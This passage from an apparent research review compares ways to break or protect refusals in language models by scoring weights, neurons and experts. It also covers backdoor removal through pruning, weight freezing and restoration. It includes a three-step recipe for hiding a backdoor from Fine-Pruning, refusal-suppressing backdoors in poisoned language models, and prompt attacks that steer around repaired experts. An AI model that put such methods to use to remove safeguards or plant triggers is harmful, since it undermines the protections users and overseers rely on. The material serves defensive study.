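These drops are harder to interpret than those of Siddiky and colleagues because *SAFEX* reports no comparison with blocking random experts and doesn't report whether the answers that weren't refusals were usable. Control experts are by definition among the most heavily used on harmful requests, so blocking them could damage the model and produce unusable answers that look like compliance.

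Damaging a model at random can be enough to lower its refusal rate. *SafeEvo* (2026) zeroed thousands of randomly chosen components in the feed-forward blocks of three models without experts. The refusal rate fell from 55% to 38% in Llama-3-8B and from 61% to 23% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but rose from 36% to 42% in a Mistral model.

Blocking a few random experts seems to do less. In DeepSeek-MoE, blocking random experts that handled about 5% of the traffic removed fewer than five of 82 refusals on average. This makes it less likely that the 20.8-point drop in the same model came from damage alone, but a fair comparison would block random experts that handle as much traffic as the control experts. None of these studies computed a gradient-based score using *SAFEX*'s contrast between requests a model refuses and rewritten versions that it often answers.

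## Can the same scores help to defend a model?

Defenders have used sensitivity scores to remove backdoors, to protect or repair refusals, and to choose which experts to train further. They often know less than the attacker. Someone removing a backdoor, for example, usually doesn't know the trigger, so they can compute scores only on clean inputs.

### Pruning neurons that are quiet on clean data

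*Fine-Pruning* (2018) introduced a defence against backdoors that later studies still use as a baseline. The neurons a backdoor uses are often inactive on clean inputs, so the defender records the average activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer on clean inputs. The defender then removes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy drops too far.

The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so the attack success rate (ASR) falls. After that, the defender removes neurons needed for clean inputs. In the three networks tested, the ASR fell sharply only once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Stopping once accuracy had fallen four points left an ASR of 0% for face recognition (down from 99%), 13% for speech (from 77%) and 35% for traffic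 signs (from 98%).

An attacker who expects this defence can evade it:

1. Train a clean network and remove its quiet neurons.
2. Train the backdoor into the neurons that are left, which clean inputs also use.
3. Put the removed neurons back with lower biases, so that they stay quiet.

The defender then wastes the early rounds of pruning on decoys. In the face network, the attack success rate (ASR) didn't fall until clean accuracy was below 23%. In the speech network, getting the ASR down to 13% reduced accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

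The full method therefore adds fine-tuning on clean data after pruning. Fine-tuning alone often fails against an ordinary backdoor because a neuron that is inactive on every clean input has a gradient of zero, so its weights don't change. Fine-tuning works better against the evasive attack because the backdoor uses neurons that clean inputs also activate.

| Network and attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, pruning and fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, before and after both |
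|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Face, evasive | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4%, 97.7% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Speech, evasive | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% | 98.8%, 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |
| Traffic signs, evasive | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0%, 87.4% |

The traffic-sign results look worse partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. A network with 87% clean accuracy would make some of those errors even without a backdoor.

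*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) prunes neurons by their peak activation instead of their average, after finding that triggers produce unusually high values in some neurons. It chooses the pruning threshold by weighing clean accuracy against the attack success rate, which a defender can't measure without the trigger.

### Pruning neurons that are sensitive to weight changes

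Gradients on clean data therefore have the same limitation as average activations. Wu and Wang (2021) avoid it in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* by making larger changes to the weights and biases. Suppose a neuron's weighted input is 1 and its bias is −1.2. The sum is −0.2, which the activation function turns into zero. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6 gives 1.4 − 0.72 = 0.68, so the neuron becomes active without any trigger.

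Wu and Wang looked for the changes of this kind, within a fixed limit, that raised the loss on clean images the most. Under these changes, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean network, mostly by misclassifying images as the attacker's target label. A defender can therefore induce the backdoor behavior without knowing the trigger.

Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), gives each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It uses gradient descent to find the masks that minimise

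α · (clean loss) + (1 − α) · (clean loss under the worst weight changes)

and removes the neurons whose masks end up below a threshold. This chooses neurons together instead of scoring them one at a time. ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to learn the masks. The table averages the results over six attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
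|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 90.5% | 12.4% | 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 87.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.0% | 21.3% | 65.4% |
| ANP | 92.5% | 1.2% | 4.0% |

ANP removed the backdoors more reliably than Fine-Pruning and kept slightly more accuracy. But all six attacks predate ANP, so none was designed to evade it.

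### Backdoors in language models

Pruning has worked less well on language models. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) compared scores for choosing which attention heads to remove from BERT, a small, early language model that they had trained to classify film reviews. A particular sentence structure triggered one backdoor, and a writing style, such as that of the Bible, triggered the other. They measured the attack's success as the share of negative reviews that the model labelled as positive.

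The gradient-based score was the size of the loss gradient for a head's key weights, which help determine where the head attends. The variance-based methods removed the heads with the lowest variance. All the scores used clean data, and the defence also included fine-tuning.

| Defence | Structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7 ± 4.0% | 35.4 ± 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 33.4 ± 3.9% | 28.2 ± 3.8% |
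| Gradient | 31.7 ± 0.9% | 30.3 ± 1.4% |
| Variance, set share per layer | 37.4 ± 0.8% | 33.0 ± 2.4% |
| Variance, with attention normalisation (PURE) | 34.5 ± 0.9% | 29.5 ± 2.2% |
| Random heads, several models combined | 37.5 ± 2.5% | 32.3 ± 4.3% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% throughout. The gradient-based score did best against the structure trigger, but a higher learning rate without any pruning came within two points of it and did better against the style trigger. Plain variance did no better than random choice. Its comparison with the gradient-based score isn't quite fair to variance, because the variance method removed a set share of heads from each layer (20% in early layers, rising to 80% in late ones), while the gradient method stopped when validation accuracy fell below 85%.

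Results also depend on the behaviour the backdoor controls. *ToxScreen* (2026) pruned poisoned language models at several levels. For a backdoor that suppresses refusals, removing half the attention heads lowered the ASR from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers lowered it to about 7%. The models kept roughly 75% of their MMLU score, but only a little over half of their margin above chance, so the backdoor weakened only somewhat faster than general ability. A second backdoor, which changed the sentiment of the model's answers, survived pruning and sometimes grew stronger as the model deteriorated. *ToxScreen* describes this backdoor as at least as widely distributed as general ability.

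Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why removing neurons can fail in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They studied models that answer questions about images, in which the attacker had fine-tuned only the adapter, the part that passes image features to the language model. They compared the main directions of the weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning. Most differed by less than 30 degrees, but under all six attacks one differed by more than 70 degrees. Removing the change along that direction cut the attack success rate to zero.

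A direction can involve many neurons that also do useful work. Suppose fine-tuning changes two weights by (3, 1), and the backdoor's direction affects both equally. The change splits into a backdoor part of (2, 2) and a useful part of (1, −1). Subtracting (2, 2) removes exactly the backdoor part, but deleting either weight leaves half of it and damages the useful part.

Fine-Pruning, ANP, clean fine-tuning and a method that prunes channels by their weights alone left at least 93% of the squared change along the backdoor directions, and some increased it. Yang and colleagues' method left at most 17%. It requires the weights from before the fine-tuning and a few clean examples. The defender fine-tunes those weights for 2 to 16 steps to learn the ordinary directions, then removes any direction in the suspect model that differs from them by more than 50 degrees. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*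 (2026) cautions that the success of backdoor removal varies with the model, the attack and how the defender intervenes.

### Freezing the weights that refusals depend on

If refusals depend on a small set of weights, freezing those weights might stop later fine-tuning from weakening the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat. They froze the weights that ranked highest for refusals, fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions, and counted how many of 100 harmful requests the model no longer refused.

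| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only when the fine-tuning was very short. With 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the weights saved only five refusals. The effect with ten examples may also have little to do with the ranking, since freezing any 67% of the weights leaves fewer to train and could slow the loss of refusals. A run that froze the same number of randomly chosen weights would show whether the ranking matters.

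Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. This is plausible because, as with edited facts, a change in one layer can override another. If the frozen weights raise the logit for the first word of a refusal by 3, training can change other weights to lower it by 4. With 67% of the weights frozen, about two billion could still change.

The same scores were more useful for finding the weights that mattered least for refusals. Removing those weights made the model slightly more resistant to attacks that manipulate how it samples its answers, and average accuracy on general tasks stayed above 0.5. Removing 10% of the weights at random reduced accuracy to below 0.5 and weakened refusals. Results were erratic for another attack, which adds an optimised string of text to the request, perhaps because the strings had been optimised for the original model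 and didn't transfer to the pruned one.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning or pruning

A defender can also let the damage happen and repair it afterwards. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, do this for companies that fine-tune a model on data supplied by customers. Their method has three steps:

1. Build an exaggeratedly safe reference model. Take a model before and after safety training on human preferences, and extend the change by another 90%. A weight that went from 1.0 to 1.2 becomes 1.38.
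2. Score the reference model's weights and mark the top 20% as critical for safety.
3. After the customer's fine-tuning, find the layers in which these weights have changed most, and copy the reference values back into them.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, 5% of which they had replaced with harmful instructions. The rows below differ only in the score used in step 2.

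| Weights restored | Scoring time | Task accuracy | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.8% | 56.6% |
| Random | – | 95.8% | 46.1% |
| Wanda | 122 s | 95.8% | 31.4% |
| SNIP | 387 s | 96.0% | 30.1% |
| NLSR's own score | 196 s | 96.2% | 20.4% |

The choice between gradients and activations made little difference here. The gradient-based SNIP beat the activation-based Wanda by 1.3 points but took three times as long. NLSR's own score did best and needs no backward pass. NLSR finds a simplified version of each layer that reproduces the layer's outputs as closely as possible, then ranks the weights of that version by size.

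Random restoration achieved about 40% of SNIP's improvement, so copying safe weights back helps even without a good ranking. The reference model also matters a lot. In tests on two other tasks, extending the safety change in step 1 lowered the share of unsafe answers by 14.5 and 16.4 points, more than the 10-point gap between using NLSR's score and using SNIP.

Pruning can weaken refusals too, because a score computed on ordinary data may give a low rank to the weights that produce them. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (HSR; Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) restores some of those weights. It first finds the attention heads whose removal most changes the model's response to harmful requests. Within those heads, it restores pruned weights that score highly on harmful requests paired with refusals, but only if they also score moderately high on ordinary data.

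One test of HSR used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, with half its weights removed. Before pruning, the model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.9% and a general performance of 90.8%.

| Score | ASR after pruning | ASR after restoring | Weights restored per million pruned | General performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 6.4% | 4.2% | 15 | 88.8% |
| Wanda | 14.5% | 11.0% | 2 | 88.6% |
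| SparseGPT | 3.1% | 2.7% | 13 | 87.3% |

Restoring weights recovered 49% of the safety lost in pruning with SNIP, 34% with SparseGPT and 27% with Wanda. These percentages don't show which score is best for choosing weights to restore, because each score was also used to choose which weights to prune, and the number of restored weights differed about sevenfold. Out of 968 test requests, restoration prevented only about 33 unsafe answers with Wanda, 21 with SNIP and 4 with SparseGPT.

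The differences before restoration are larger. Pruning with SparseGPT without restoring any weights left a much lower ASR than pruning with Wanda and then restoring weights, with general performance little more than one point lower. The choice of pruning method therefore mattered more for safety than restoring weights did. SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps, which may explain part of its advantage.

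Selective restoration does save space. In the Wanda-pruned model, restoring the whole heads put back 650 times as many weights as HSR did, and on one of the two safety tests it left an ASR of 9.4%, compared with 9.0% for HSR.

Contrastive scores can also help a defender who wants fewer refusals of harmless requests. In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) train one set of weight changes to make a model safer and another to make it refuse less. They then use SNIP and a set difference to choose which changes to keep, so that the two sets conflict less. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the average attack success rate (ASR) on unseen harmful requests fell from 21% to 7.5%, and refusals of harmless requests on one test fell from 8% to 3.3%, with no loss of general performance.

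### Strengthening selected experts

In an MoE model, fine-tuning for safety can appear to succeed because the router learns to avoid unsafe experts, which stay unsafe. Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut. Their method, RASA, tries to prevent it by training experts and routers in turn:

1. Pair harmful requests that the model refuses with rewritten versions that it answers.
2. Select the experts that the router chooses more often for the rewritten versions.
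3. Train only those experts to refuse, with the router frozen.
4. Freeze the experts, and train the router to treat the rewritten requests like the originals.

Before training, OLMoE gave harmless responses to 10% to 47% of requests under three kinds of attack. After training on all three, it did so for 98% to 100%. Its scores on general benchmarks held steady or rose, but it refused more harmless requests (24%, up from 17%). For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that rate rose from 5% to 24%. Fine-tuning all of Qwen's weights on a single attack made it refuse 50% to 97% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 16% under RASA.

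To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues forced the trained OLMoE models to use the original model's routing while they read the prompt. The share of harmless responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61% for the fully fine-tuned models, but only to 94–96% for the models trained with RASA.

Selecting about 10% to 15% of the experts per layer (6 to 10 of 64 in OLMoE and 16 to 21 of 128 in Qwen) gave the best balance. Selecting fewer left the models less safe, while selecting more reduced general performance and led to more unnecessary refusals.

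However, the selection changes from batch to batch, and over all of OLMoE's training it included 234 to 265 of the model's 1,024 experts. Between 86% and 96% of these were in the first four layers, which hold only 256 experts. Training therefore selected most of the experts in those layers at some point and almost none elsewhere. This does not fit well with a selection of 10% to 15% in every layer, and suggests the choice of layers mattered more than the ranking within them.

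The concentration depends on how the scores are combined across batches. As with gradients, large values of opposite sign cancel in a mean, so an expert can rank near the top in single batches but low on average. When Liang and colleagues averaged over batches before ranking, the top 128 experts were spread almost evenly over the 16 layers. They conclude that differences in the early layers have high variance but not a high mean. They didn't report training the experts chosen by the mean, so it isn't clear which ranking makes the better defence.

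The selected experts accounted for much of the repair. Resetting them to their original weights cut the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, whereas resetting the same number of random experts cut it only to 92%. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%.

### Does a defender's ranking have to match an attacker's?

A defender removing a backdoor can't reproduce a ranking that needs triggered inputs. Fine-Pruning assumes that the attacker used neurons with low activation on clean inputs, so an attacker can evade its pruning step by using other neurons. ANP and the method of Yang and colleagues use signs of the backdoor itself, such as the model predicting the target label when its weights are changed, or an update direction that clean training doesn't produce, so the defender doesn't need to know how the attacker chose where to put the backdoor.

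A defender can compute the same ranking for refusals as an attacker, but protecting the highest-ranked weights isn't enough. Fine-tuning attacks still worked on Llama-2 when those weights were frozen, and they didn't require a ranking. Repairing a model doesn't depend on one exact ranking either. NLSR got similar results with Wanda and SNIP, and RASA worked about equally well with experts chosen by integrated gradients, although those scores took roughly 40 times as long to compute.

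What the attacker can change matters more. Liang and colleagues tested an attacker who could inspect OLMoE's weights but change only the prompt. The attacker searched for text that would avoid the repaired experts. The attack succeeded 85% of the time on the original model, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. An attacker who can edit the weights can more simply reset the repaired experts, which undoes most of the defence. RASA was also weaker against an automated attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation. Only 20% of responses were harmless, or 45% to 55% with a version of RASA designed for conversations.

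Wei and colleagues propose making the weights behind refusals harder to isolate, but they haven't tested this. Refusals would need to share weights with abilities the attacker wants to keep, so that deleting those weights would damage the abilities too. If refusals were spread over more weights that did nothing else, an attacker could still find and delete them all. The evasive attack on Fine-Pruning used the same principle against the defender, by putting the backdoor in neurons that the defender needed to keep.

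Such overlap would protect against deletion but not necessarily against retraining, which can change a shared weight without destroying its other uses. Training more components doesn't guarantee robustness either. Full fine-tuning could change every expert in OLMoE, but the resulting model resisted the adaptive prompt attack much less well than the one trained with RASA.
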